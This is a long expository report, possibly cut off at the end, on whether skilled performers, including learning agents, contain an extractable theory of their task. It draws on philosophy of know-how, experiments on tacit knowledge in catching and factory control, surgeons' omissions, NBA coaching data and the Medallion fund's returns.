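# Being good at a task and understanding the task: whether a successful black box yields a theory

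## The distinction, and the argument to be tested

A person or a machine can do a task very well even when no one, including the performer, can explain how. Philosophers have discussed this gap between doing and explaining since Plato, and engineers met it again in programs that learn from examples. Such a program can sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, though nobody had managed to write down adequate rules for doing so. Some people conclude that anything so successful must contain the explanation, and that we can therefore get a theory from it. Others conclude that nobody needs the explanation if the program or person already succeeds.

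Suppose a prospector keeps finding diamonds but can explain where he digs only by saying that the place felt right. A mining company should hire him, but he is not yet a geologist. He would become one when he could explain, for example, that diamonds turn up where material from deep in the crust has come to the surface, and describe the signs of it. Other people could then learn those signs and look for new ones. They could also ask questions that his knack doesn't help with, such as whether a laboratory could copy the conditions of the deep crust and make the mine unnecessary. How often a theory proves useful in this way is an empirical question.

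In this report, a *task* is anything that a performer can do better or worse by a stated measure, such as finding diamonds, predicting orbits or winning at chess. *Skill* is reliable success at a task, whether or not the performer can explain it. The *study* of a task is the attempt to say, in a form that other people can share, what makes for success at it and why. A successful study produces a *theory*, an explicit account that people can pass on and use to derive answers to new questions. The prospector has skill but no theory. His *tacit knowledge* is what he uses but cannot put into words. To the mining company he is a *black box*, a performer whose outputs anyone can see but whose way of reaching them is hidden or impossible to follow.

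Plato drew roughly this distinction. In the *Gorgias*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* explains, Socrates separates a craft from mere experience by asking whether the practitioner can give an account of what he provides and of its cause. Plato's *Laws* contrasts two doctors in a similar way. The slave doctor works from experience and has no account of his procedure. He laughs at the doctor of free men, who explains the treatment to his patients, for trying to turn the sick into physicians.

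Aristotle gave unexplained skill more credit in *Metaphysics*. He observed that people with experience do better than people who have only theory, because a physician has to cure a particular person, such as Callias or Socrates, and not man in general. He still thought that people who know the cause are wiser, and he took the ability to teach as a sign of that knowledge. He compared manual workers who act from habit to fire, which burns without knowing what it does, and the comparison also describes a black box fairly well.

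### A quarrel about rationality

People easily confuse a task with the study of that task when the task is itself a kind of thinking. A disagreement between two Harvard psychologists is an example. Steven Pinker's *Rationality* (2021) praises reason and teaches its tools. In *Re Rationality*, Howard Gardner agreed with much of the book but doubted that making people more rational would necessarily make the world better. He wanted more weight on religion, relationships and respect. He argued that widening one's circle of friends is easier than mastering Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) and would do the species more good. Hitler, Stalin and Mao, in his view, could reason perfectly well but lacked respect for other people. Gardner still said that he would like his friends and students to be as rational as possible.

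Pinker's usual answer to critics of reason, which he credits to the philosopher Thomas Nagel and repeats in *Why We Are Not Living in a Post-Truth Era*, is that anyone who argues against reason has already accepted it by arguing. The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't seem to answer someone like Gardner, who never proposed to stop reasoning. The argument also proves too much, because if merely arguing puts a person on the side of rationality, there is no one on the other side for the book to persuade.

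The exchange fed a wider discussion of rationality in early 2022. Nearly everybody lives by rules of thumb and calculates when the rules conflict or the case is strange, so the dispute can't simply be between people who calculate everything and people who prefer rules of thumb. No one calculates everything. A person who estimated the expected value of answering each scam email would lose hours, and one slip in the arithmetic could cost him his savings. Defenders of tradition don't keep every tradition either.

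Describing the quarrel as one between explicit reasoning and intuition fails in much the same way. Intuition lets a person tell a dog from a cat even though every rule on offer (dogs are bigger, cats have pointed ears) has exceptions. Good physicians depend on it. An experienced doctor and a new intern may list the same reasons for and against suspecting an infection, but only the doctor knows which ones matter. Image-recognition programs now do something similar with very large matrix multiplications, which makes intuition much less mysterious. No serious advocate of reason wants to get rid of these programs because their reasoning isn't explicit.

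The most influential rival definition judges rationality by results. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, started from Newcomb's problem, in which a being named Omega offers a player two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the player would take B alone, and otherwise nothing. Omega's predictions have been right 99 times out of 100. The dominant view among philosophers, as Yudkowsky reports it, is that the player should take both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and taking both leaves the player $1,000 better off whatever B contains. Yet if Omega's record holds for both sorts of player, those who take only box B get about $990,000 on average, and those who take both get about $11,000. Yudkowsky concluded that if supposedly irrational people predictably beat the rational ones, the rational ones have the wrong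 idea of rationality, and that someone who gets the answer wrong cannot defend himself by saying he reasoned properly.

This definition leaves room for habit and intuition wherever they work better. Pinker's is similar. In an interview with Nautilus, he described rationality as the use of knowledge to attain goals. But nobody opposes winning, so the definition gives very little guidance about what to learn or teach. Later writers in Yudkowsky's circle have backed away from the slogan. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* treats it as a corrective for people who cling to rituals of logic that get in the way of their goals, but argues that it misleads anyone who takes it as a definition. *Rationality is not systematized winning* is harsher, and doubts that a decade of repeating the phrase has made anyone more effective. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2023 that a person's winnings are a sanity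 check on how rational that person can claim to have been, which is a much weaker and more defensible claim. In the terms set out above, the slogan makes rationality a skill.

The alternative is to treat rationality as a study. On this view, rationality is the study of truth-seeking, as geology is the study of rocks. Truth-seeking is already a kind of study, so rationality becomes the study of study, and people can confuse the two levels. Geologists who argue over whether a sample is schist or shale are arguing about a rock. When they argue over whether to date it by the argon-argon or the potassium-argon method, they are arguing about how to study rocks. Their study must be explicit and other people must be able to check it, but nobody expects this of the rocks. The study of thinking is itself thinking, so people wrongly conclude that all good *thinking* must be explicit because a *science*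 of thinking must be.

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the standard counterexample. He said that when he heard a problem, he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains a further fraction, and so on). He then asked himself which one, and it came to him. He had the right answer but could not tell anyone else how to find the next one.

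On this reading, Pinker and Gardner can both be partly right. Gardner's claim resembles the claim that village healers served the sick better than the learned physicians of antiquity did. That may well be true, since the physicians believed in four humours and bled their patients, while the healers mostly gave them herbs. But it is a claim about medicine, which someone could test with a controlled trial. A person can use study to argue that an unstudied practice works best, and Pinker counts that use of study as a point for the physicians. A further claim is that having theories at all, even false ones, was the step that eventually led to a medicine better than the healers' herbs. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about history, and nobody can test it by rerunning the past without those theories.

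The same distinction explains why some contests measure the wrong thing. Comparing the profits of companies founded by Keynes, Hayek and Marx would not show who was the best economist. Economists study how people make money, among other things, but profits would only measure how well these three made it. The two abilities probably go together to some extent, since understanding supply and demand must help in business, and Keynes did well as an investor. A forecasting tournament likewise ranks people by how well they forecast, and the winner may be no better at explaining method than the prospector is at explaining the earth's crust.

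On another view, explicit reasoning deserves its prestige even where it is not the best way to get things right. People learning a craft pick up simple rules, such as that a sentence has a verb or that a program's functions are short. Experts who care only about the result break these rules when that works better. But where people distrust one another's motives, they turn the rules into norms and criticise anyone who breaks them. This loses some good exceptions but prevents a larger number of bad ones. The rules of rationality may be norms of this sort. Consistency, valid argument and updating by Bayes' rule are provably best only under ideal conditions, but a community that insists on them is harder for a clever advocate to mislead. If so, an explicit account has a use apart from improving results. For example, a mining company that learned that its prospector owned the land next door would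 want to hear his reasons, however good his record.

### Speakers and grammarians

Language is a clearer case than rationality, because nearly everyone can use a language but very few people have a theory of how it works. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) held that every speaker has mastered a grammar, a system of rules that assigns structures to sentences, but may be unaware of the rules and even unable to become aware of them. What speakers say about their own knowledge may also be wrong. Most people would find one of his examples, "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", awkward, and many would call it bad grammar. On Chomsky's account, the grammar permits the sentence, and it sounds awkward for other reasons, such as the limits of memory. We can therefore treat speakers' reactions as good evidence about the language without relying on their explanations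 of those reactions.

The opposite case, theory without the skill, is common among linguists. Franz Boas, who shaped the study of Native American languages in the early twentieth century, insisted that a researcher needs a command of the language. But Thomas (2020) recounts in *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork* that Boas never became fluent in the language of any group he studied. He worked through English and Chinook Jargon, a trade pidgin of the Pacific Northwest, and for some forty years he wrote and spoke only English to George Hunt, who collected texts for him in Kwak'wala. Margaret Speas, a linguist who has worked on Navajo for years, writes in *Someone Else's Language* that linguists are "more skilled at discovering mechanics than driving". She holds that only Navajo speakers know best how to speak their language, and that asking a linguist to design a language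 course is like asking a geologist to help build a stone wall.

The study still depends on the skill. Someone who lacks the skill can produce the theory, but somebody must have it for there to be anything to describe. Boas needed Hunt. Kenneth Hale, who taught Speas, went further and believed that only native speakers have the subtle knowledge that complete insight into a language requires, so he spent his career training them as linguists.

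### Policies, regret and world models

Researchers who build learning machines have exact terms for skill, which also apply to people. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, but it need not give reasons. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on the chosen measure. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does on that measure than an optimal one.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a maintenance robot as its running example. The robot finds a faulty machine and can either try to repair it or alert an engineer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that half of all faults are minor, that a repair succeeds 90% of the time on a minor fault and 20% of the time on a major one, and that alerting the engineer works 60% of the time for either. The optimal policy is to repair minor faults and alert the engineer to major ones.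 It succeeds in 75% of cases, the average of 90% and 60%. A policy of always attempting the repair succeeds in 55%, so its regret is 20 percentage points.

Richens and colleagues use a proportional version. They say that an agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to a given complexity,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves it).

For a robot that starts with a major fault, always repairing gives 20% while the best policy gives 60%, so δ must be at least two thirds. The condition must hold for each goal separately, so an agent cannot make up for failing at one goal by excelling at another.

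A *world model* is information sufficient to predict what follows from each action in each situation. For the robot, it consists of the success rates, which are 90% and 20% for repairs and 60% for the engineer. Richens and colleagues define it formally as an estimate, within a stated error bound, of the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. The optimal policy specifies what to do but contains none of these figures, and many different sets of success rates would lead to the same two-line policy. The world model is still not a theory, because someone who had the figures could predict how often repairs will fail, but the figures would not explain why major faults are so hard to fix.

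### The argument, and the claim that rivals it

A policy, a world model and a theory are therefore three different things, and the argument that a successful black box yields a theory has to get from one to the next. It needs three premises:

1. A good performer must contain a model of its task.
2. People can get that model out.
3. What comes out is a theory that people can understand.

Applied to the prospector, the opening premise is that he has information in his head about how diamonds lie in the ground, and that his record would be impossible without it. But perhaps he has only unconnected habits that happen to suit his district. Chomsky thought it obvious that speakers have internalised a grammar, but the equivalent claim may not hold for every skilled performer. Richens and colleagues claim to have proved a general version of the premise, that any agent that can handle a sufficiently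 varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The premise about getting the model out concerns *extraction*, which means turning what a performer has learned into a form that others can read and use. Success can depend on the method as much as on the performer. In 1915 the linguist Edward Sapir worked with a man whom scholars called Ishi, apparently the last speaker of Southern Yana, a Californian language. Ishi's command of the language was not in doubt, but he fell ill during the work and died soon afterwards, and Sapir's analysis was full of gaps. Sapir blamed Ishi's poor English; Thomas puts much of the blame on Sapir's attachment to working through English. Sapir did better with the words for relatives when he laid out a family tree in paper clips, using one colour for males and another for females. For artificial agents, Richens and colleagues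 give a procedure that recovers the model from the agent's choices alone.

That procedure returns transition probabilities, but the last premise is that the extracted model will be, or that someone can turn it into, an account from which people can derive answers to new questions. A table with ten million entries might predict perfectly and still give a reader nothing to reason with. All three premises have to hold of the same performer, because a geologist can use its model only if people can extract and follow it.

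The rival claim is that a good enough policy makes theory unnecessary. If the prospector never misses, the company can get its diamonds without geology. Aristotle's remark about experience and the cure of Callias gives this claim some support, and it will appeal to anyone who thinks rationality consists entirely in winning. It does not contradict the three premises, because whether a black box can yield a theory is a separate question from whether anyone needs one.

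The argument depends heavily on which cases "good enough" covers. A *distribution shift* occurs when new cases differ from those a performer was trained or tested on. The prospector who never misses in his own valley faces one when the company sends him to another continent. His record at home does not settle how well he will do there, and because he cannot say what he was responding to in the valley, the company cannot easily check whether the new ground has it.

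## Skilled people who cannot say how they do it

The prospector cannot say how he decides where to dig. He may know facts about the ground but lack the words for them. Or his skill may not consist of facts, in which case helping him express himself won't produce a theory. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true, and psychologists have tested what skilled people can report.

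### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that knowing how to act amounts to knowing truths about how to act. His best-known argument is that this would require an infinite amount of thinking before anyone did anything. Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct it, but one version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has three premises:

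1. Anyone who performs an action uses his knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing that some proposition is true.
3. To use his knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate that proposition.

A sailor who ties a knot uses his knowledge of how to tie it. If this is knowledge of a proposition, he has to contemplate the proposition to use it. But contemplating is also an action, so he must know how to do that too, which means contemplating a further proposition about how to contemplate, and so on without end. He could then never tie the knot. Sailors do tie knots, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the claim that knowing how is a kind of knowing that.

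Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that the argument needs two incompatible readings of "action". The premise about action is plausible only for things that people do intentionally. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips and tumbles doesn't. People often contemplate a proposition without intending to. A driver who brakes at a red light uses his knowledge that the light is red without setting out to contemplate that fact. If contemplation isn't intentional, it needs no know-how of its own, and the regress never starts. Carl Ginet had already attacked the premise about contemplation in 1975, arguing that someone who turns a knob and pushes to leave a room uses his knowledge that this opens the door, without putting any proposition to himself.

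Stanley and Williamson hold that a person who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious difficulty is that a beginner can know this and still be unable to swim, for example after an instructor points at someone in the pool and truly says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." Defenders of the view usually answer that the beginner doesn't know the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", which is roughly the form in which a swimmer knows it. Critics find this notion obscure, and some suspect that it is know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that a particular system can already execute.

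Stanley and Williamson's account is still highly contested, according to Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021), which notes newer theories on both sides. Brian Weatherson has repaired the regress argument against their account by replacing intentional actions with intelligent ones. A driver who remembers to check his blind spot does something intelligent without necessarily intending to remember, and recalling the right knowledge at the right moment seems intelligent in the same way. Stanley later proposed that automatic mechanisms stop the regress, but *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that they cannot adequately explain skilled action. Another critic offers the counterexample of Henry M., who could not retain new facts after brain surgery but could still acquire new skills.

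Settling this long debate would do less than one might expect to show whether a performer can yield a theory. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the swimmer knows a true proposition, but it may be one of the form "*this* is a way to swim", where "this" refers to something he can demonstrate only by swimming. Nobody could derive an answer to a new question from that proposition. If Ryle is right, a scientist could still watch the swimmer and write a correct theory of swimming, much as linguists write grammars for speakers who can't state the rules.

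A less famous argument of Ryle's is more informative about theories. Adapting a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's, he imagined a student who accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gives him another statement to accept, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. He accepts this too and still doesn't see it. More statements won't help, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. Likewise, a theory is no use to someone without the skill to apply it, so even the geologist must have some know-how that isn't in the textbook.

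Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, developed this into a general doctrine, which he called tacit knowledge. He summarized it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book he gave the rule by which cyclists keep their balance. For a given angle of lean, a cyclist steers along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

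### The sugar factory

Polanyi's examples are persuasive, but they don't measure how far doing and telling come apart. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tried to measure it with small computer simulations, the best known of which is a sugar factory. The player chooses the size of the workforce each round, from 1 to 12 (in hundreds of workers), and the computer shows the output, also from 1 to 12 (in thousands of tons). The player tries to reach an output of 9 and keep it there. Nobody tells him the equation, which is

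output now = 2 × workforce − previous output + chance,

where chance adds −1, 0 or 1 at random.

The factory is harder to run than it looks. Suppose output is 6 and a sensible manager who wants 9 sets the workforce at 9 units and keeps it there. Leaving chance aside, output rises to 12 (18 − 6), falls to 6 (18 − 12), and keeps alternating between the two. The right method is to set the workforce halfway between the target and the last output, which is 7 or 8 when the last output was 6.

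Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining the system to people helped them answer the questions but did not improve their control, unless they also had to talk through their decisions while controlling it.

Berry and Broadbent also reported that the people who controlled the system best tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Many psychologists took this as a sign of two separate ways of learning, one conscious and one not. But the questions were about what happens when a given workforce follows a given output, and good players see few of these combinations because they reach the target quickly and stay near it. Bad players move around the whole system and see many. In two later experiments, the better players had indeed met fewer combinations, and the people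 who had met more could answer more of the questions. The negative correlation therefore reflects what the players had seen more than any barrier to putting skill into words.

David Shanks and Mark St John made a broader objection in 1994, when they reviewed this kind of research and found no satisfactory case of knowledge that guides behaviour but that people can't report. They said a test must ask about the information people actually use. A player who remembers which workforce worked last time may control the factory well without knowing the equation, so a question about the equation would miss what the player knows. The test must also be sensitive enough to detect whatever people know, since they may keep quiet about a hunch or fail to recall at a desk what they notice while performing. A verbal test that fails either requirement will make skilled people look more ignorant than they are.

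### How people catch a ball

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, designed their experiments around these two demands. They chose catching because psychologists largely agree on the cue people use, at least for a ball coming straight towards them. The cue is the angle of the catcher's gaze above the horizontal as he follows the ball.

Take a ball that leaves the thrower at eye level and comes down to eye level after *T* seconds, travelling forwards at a steady speed *v*. With no air resistance, its height above eye level after *t* seconds is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its remaining distance from the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*). For a catcher standing at that point, the tangent of the angle of gaze is height divided by distance:

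tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / 2*v*.

The remaining time cancels, so the tangent grows at a constant rate, and the angle keeps rising but more and more slowly. This is no longer true if the catcher stands anywhere else. The figures below are for a throw that lands 20 metres away after two seconds (taking *g* as 10 metres per second squared).

| Time | Catcher at the landing point | Catcher 5 m too far back | Catcher 5 m too close |
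|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 14° | 11° | 21° |
| 1.0 s (top of the flight) | 27° | 18° | 45° |
| 1.5 s | 37° | 21° | 90° (overhead) |
| 2.0 s | 45° | 0° | behind him |

A catcher can use this pattern without knowing the mathematics. If he is running forwards and his gaze starts to drop, the ball will fall short and he should speed up. If his gaze starts to rise faster and faster, the ball will go over him and he should slow down. When he is running backwards, he makes the opposite adjustments. As long as he keeps the angle rising at a decreasing rate, he and the ball will arrive together, although he never works out where. The rule also works when there is air resistance, and according to Reed and colleagues it accounts for 99% of the variation in how people run.

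In the first experiment, Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who thought themselves above average at ball games how they would know whether to move forwards or backwards for a ball thrown from 20 metres. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze. He worked it out on the spot, and his account of how people use it was wrong. Some of the others put it down to experience but could not say what experience had taught them. The rest said they judged by the top of the ball's flight, running forwards if it was nearer the thrower and backwards if it was nearer themselves. They can't be doing this, because people start running in the right direction before the ball reaches the top. As the table shows, the gaze of someone in the right place also keeps rising as the ball passes the top, which is easy to see only from the side.

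In the second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the cue, the angle of gaze, to 24 students and asked how it would change for five different throws from 8 metres away. The students did very well on most throws, with accuracy as high as 98%, but accuracy fell to 28% for the ball caught in front of the eyes. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down, presumably because the ball does. They were as confident about this answer as about the others. The seven who played for their university or region did no better than the rest.

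In the last experiment, nine students actually caught balls while a camera recorded what happened. Reed and colleagues told them to attend to their gaze and, straight after each throw, to choose from seven descriptions of how it had moved. In the catches closest to eye level, everyone's gaze had risen throughout at a decreasing rate, but only one student chose that description. Six said that their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the end.

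Shanks and St John were partly right about sensitivity. The average score for balls caught at eye level rose from 0.28, when people had to describe an imagined throw, to 0.53, when they could choose a description just after a catch (a difference of borderline statistical significance). But these people gave a definite wrong answer, often with confidence, so they were not withholding a hunch. Shanks and St John had also argued that a speaker's grammar might be stored in something like the connection weights of a neural network, which nobody could be expected to report. That argument is harder to apply here, since anyone can in principle tell whether their eyes are moving up or down.

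People might instead control some other quantity that changes with the angle of gaze. Reed and colleagues answer that any such quantity would be so closely tied to the angle that someone conscious of it could easily have worked out the right description. This is reasonable but not conclusive. The samples were also small. Only two of the nine catchers counted as skilled, so the lack of a link between skill and accurate description in that group means little by itself. Those two were more confident than the non-players, though, averaging 7.7 out of 10 against 5.4.

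These experiments suggest that asking skilled performers is an unreliable way to get a theory of what they do. The catchers believed that their gaze went up and then down as they ran, but anyone who ran that way would never catch the ball, and they did not in fact run that way. Researchers found the correct theory by working out the geometry and filming people running. McLeod and Maass studied an artificial case, a small neural network that they bred through about 50 generations, keeping the variants that got closest to the ball. It ended up following the same gaze rule as people, although nobody had programmed the rule in and the network could not state it.

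### Whether the best performers give the best advice

People who can't explain their own skill might still be better than others at helping a learner, and most of us assume they are when we pick a teacher. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) tested this assumption in a series of studies with 8,693 participants. Most of them played Word Scramble, a game that gives players 60 seconds to find words in a four-by-four grid of letters.

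When researchers asked more than 1,100 players whose advice they would like, most chose the top performers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes how the researchers tested this preference. They had 100 people play six rounds and write advice for future players. Another 2,085 people then played, some with advice from a randomly chosen adviser and some with none. The players who received advice improved, but advice from the best performers helped no more, on average, than advice from the others. A similar study with darts gave similar results. The best performers thought their advice was the best, and so did the people who read it without knowing anything about who wrote it. Two assistants rated the advice for seven properties, such as how authoritative and how articulate it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted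 how helpful people found the advice, and it had no relation to how much the advice actually helped.

The word "expert" in that headline overstates the skill of the Word Scramble advisers, who had played for six minutes in all. The best of 100 such people may not know much that the others don't, and a comparison of grandmasters with club players could come out differently. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, adds that learners with more time might have made use of the longer lists of tips. She also reports the researchers' distinction between advice on how to do something and advice on what to do. A billionaire investor may be unable to teach anyone to invest, but his choice of shares may still be worth copying. The mining company likewise uses its prospector for advice on what to do.

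One explanation from Levari and colleagues is that practice makes conscious thought unnecessary, so good performers don't think to mention the basics. Research on surgeons supports this. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, ten trauma surgeons described how to insert an emergency shunt. Those who spoke from unaided memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. In a comparison at the University of Southern California, three experts teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck omitted 71% of the points of clinical knowledge on a list researchers had compiled with other surgeons, and about half of the physical actions. The omissions are smaller for simple procedures. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues found that surgeons left out 27% to 40% of the steps in basic surgical skills.

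Part of this gap may come from the lists. Researchers usually build them by combining what several surgeons say, and for Yeung and colleagues' basic skills, all three surgeons shared only 30% to 48% of the steps. A surgeon who "omits" a step may simply do the operation another way. But that can hardly account for all of it, because better questions recover much of what is missing. Cognitive task analysis is a structured interview that takes an expert through a procedure and asks about each decision. One trauma surgeon interviewed in this way gave a more accurate and complete description than several colleagues who spoke unprompted. The surgeons evidently knew far more than they volunteered, and in this respect they differ from the ball catchers, who still gave wrong answers after careful prompting. An expert's silence doesn't reveal which of these two conditions he is in. (Researchers can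 also skip the interview and fit a statistical formula to an expert's past judgments.)

### Star players as coaches

Professional basketball offers a larger test, because its records cover both how well people played and how well they later coached. Larry Bird, one of its greatest players, said that he had often passed the ball and not realised it until a moment later, according to a contribution to Minds Online, a web conference of philosophers. Yet he won more than 60% of his games as a head coach in the National Basketball Association (NBA).

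Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011), in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 68 NBA head coaches over seven seasons from 1996 to 2003. Coaches who had never played in the league won 44.5% of their games. Former players who had never been all-stars won 48.8%, and former all-stars won 53.3%. After adjusting for the players' pay and other factors, they estimated the advantage of a former all-star at 5.9 to 11.4 percentage points. They estimate that, in a league of 29 teams, a team with a typical former all-star as coach places about six positions higher than one whose coach never played in the league. The result remained when they excluded Larry Bird and a few other famous coaches.

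Some of the difference in win rates existed before the coaches arrived. Teams that went on to hire a former all-star had won 46.9% of their games over the previous three years, against 43.2% for teams that went on to hire a non-player. Over the four years from the new coach's arrival, the figures were 49.9% and 41.0%. The gap more than doubled, which is some evidence of a real effect, but comparing only the later win rates would exaggerate it.

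Later work has mostly found a weaker link between playing and coaching ability. Schleu, Klasmeier and colleagues (2024), in *The Longitudinal Validity of Performance-Based Promotion in the NBA*, registered their hypotheses in advance and collected data on all 329 head coaches up to 2020, of whom 157 had played in the league. Among these former players, being one standard deviation better as a player was associated with being only 0.13 of a standard deviation better as a coach, so playing ability accounted for less than 2% of the differences in coaching performance. The link was no stronger for former point guards, who direct the play, which might seem the best training for coaching. Zhou, He and Deng (2024), in *Why do leaders matter?*, re-estimated the original equations with three decades of data and found that former players did not win significantly more regular-season games as coaches,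 though they did better in the playoffs. Berri, Leeds and colleagues, in *The Role of Managers in Team Performance*, found that most coaches have no statistically significant effect on their teams. If so, coaches may differ too little in their effects for playing records to predict much.

These results suggest a weak positive relationship, but the true one could be stronger. A famous player can get a coaching job because of his fame, while someone who never played in the league usually has to prove himself as a coach elsewhere first. This would make the non-players in the sample unusually good coaches and hide some of the benefit of having played. The former players also all belong to a tiny elite, and differences among them predict less than differences across the whole population would.

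Even a strong correlation would not explain why great players make better coaches. Goodall and colleagues suggest that they may understand the game more deeply, but also that highly paid players may listen to them more readily and that good players may want to join their teams. Fame could produce the last two effects even if the coach had nothing to teach. *Where the stars still shine* attributes the advantage of former all-stars to their being role models and to their ability to train and motivate players. Schleu and colleagues tested whether coaches who had been better players were also better at putting together effective line-ups, a more intellectual skill. They found no sign of this, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

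Coaching is also a task. A coach's win rate measures how well he gets other people to play, and he may do that by instinct, with no more of a theory than he had as a player. A club can reasonably use a weak correlation between playing and coaching success as a tie-breaker when choosing a coach, but the correlation doesn't show that playing well and understanding the game are the same ability.

A correlation between skill and the ability to explain it in people also may not hold for other performers. Someone who has played a game for twenty years has usually also talked about it, read about it, argued with teammates and watched others fail. Any of these could improve their ability to explain the game, though none of them is part of playing well. A program that learned the game only from wins and losses would have practiced it without doing any of these things.

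## Black boxes that make money

Some of the most successful investors of the past forty years have said almost nothing about their methods. The best known is Renaissance Technologies, a New York firm founded by Jim Simons, a mathematician and former code breaker. Its Medallion fund trades on patterns that computers find in market data.

Medallion grew at a compound rate of 63.3% a year before fees and 37.7% after them from 1988 to 2018, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Was Renaissance's Success Luck or Skill and Was It Behind Trump's Victory?* (2019). The often-quoted figure of 66% is the plain average of the yearly returns before fees. The compound rate is a better guide, because a gain of 100% followed by a loss of 50% averages 25% but leaves an investor where he started. At 37.7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $20 million in 31 years. Nobody made that much, because the fund pays out its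 profits to stay small. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success* adds that Medallion never had a losing year before fees and had only one after them.

The fund charges very high fees. Gregory Zuckerman, whose book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) made its yearly returns public, puts them at 5% of assets plus 44% of profits from 2002 onwards. The fund is now open only to Renaissance's employees and a few other people with ties to the firm, so most of the fees go from employees to their own company. The return before fees is the better measure of how well the fund trades.

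According to Econlib, an online economics library, the firm began by having computers search for price changes that seemed to recur reliably and could support very short trades. Some of the firm's statisticians said their bets worked only 50% to 51% of the time after costs. Even an edge this small can be profitable over many bets. If each bet wins or loses $1 and wins 50.5% of the time, the average gain is one cent a bet. After 100 bets, the expected profit is $1, and luck typically moves the result by $10 either way. After a million bets, the expected profit is $10,000, and luck typically moves it by only $1,000. This calculation holds only if the bets are mostly independent.

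Zuckerman reports that Simons's researchers liked to have an explanation for a pattern but did not insist on one. By 1997, more than half of the signals they were finding were ones they could not fully explain. They still traded on many of these if the statistics were strong enough, but they rejected patterns that seemed absurd. They also saw an advantage in patterns they could not explain, because other traders would probably have already found any strong pattern that made obvious sense and traded it away.

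Medallion is a black box in two ways. Outsiders can't see how it trades because Renaissance keeps this secret. The people inside can see every signal but can't explain why some of them work, and only this second kind of black box resembles the prospector.

People can still learn something from the results alone. One version of the efficient-market hypothesis holds that nobody can consistently beat the market by studying past prices, because traders have already acted on the information in them. In a short 2019 paper, Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, asked whether Medallion was the ultimate counterexample. High returns are often a reward for bearing risk, but two of Medallion's best years were 2000 and 2008, when share prices fell heavily, so its returns can't simply have been a reward for holding shares through bad times. Cornell concluded that no theory of rational markets adequately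 explains them. He told Institutional Investor that he had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had never seen anything like it. Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, retorted that this reflects Cornell's thinking more than it does the fund.

Cornell's evidence seems to refute the strict version of the hypothesis. It is consistent with a milder version, that markets are very hard to beat and the few who beat them spend a lot to do it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices have to leave some profit for people who pay to study them, since otherwise nobody would.

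Someone who knew all 31 of Medallion's yearly returns still could not name one trade to make tomorrow, or say which patterns the fund uses, why they exist or how long they will last. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) calls the fund a useful counterexample for efficient-market theorists that offers "few (if any) investment insights". Even Renaissance has not repeated the result with larger sums. In 2016, a slow year for Medallion, it made 25% after fees, while the firm's two funds for outside investors made 21.5% and 10.7%. In the first seven months of 2026, those two funds made 4.5% and 14%, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026).

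### Telling skill from luck

All this assumes that Medallion's success was not luck, which we can check roughly with a short calculation. An investor's *Sharpe ratio* is his average yearly return above what cash would have earned, divided by the volatility (the standard deviation) of his returns. Borrowing to invest more raises both in the same proportion and doesn't change the ratio, so the ratio is a fairer measure than the return.

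An average over more years contains less noise. Its standard error, the amount by which luck typically moves it, is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. The *t*-statistic counts how many standard errors the average lies above zero:

*t* ≈ average excess return ÷ (volatility ÷ √years) = Sharpe ratio × √years.

Many researchers use a *t* of 2 as their threshold. An investor with no skill has about a 2% chance of reaching it over any given period. The time needed to reach it depends heavily on the ratio.

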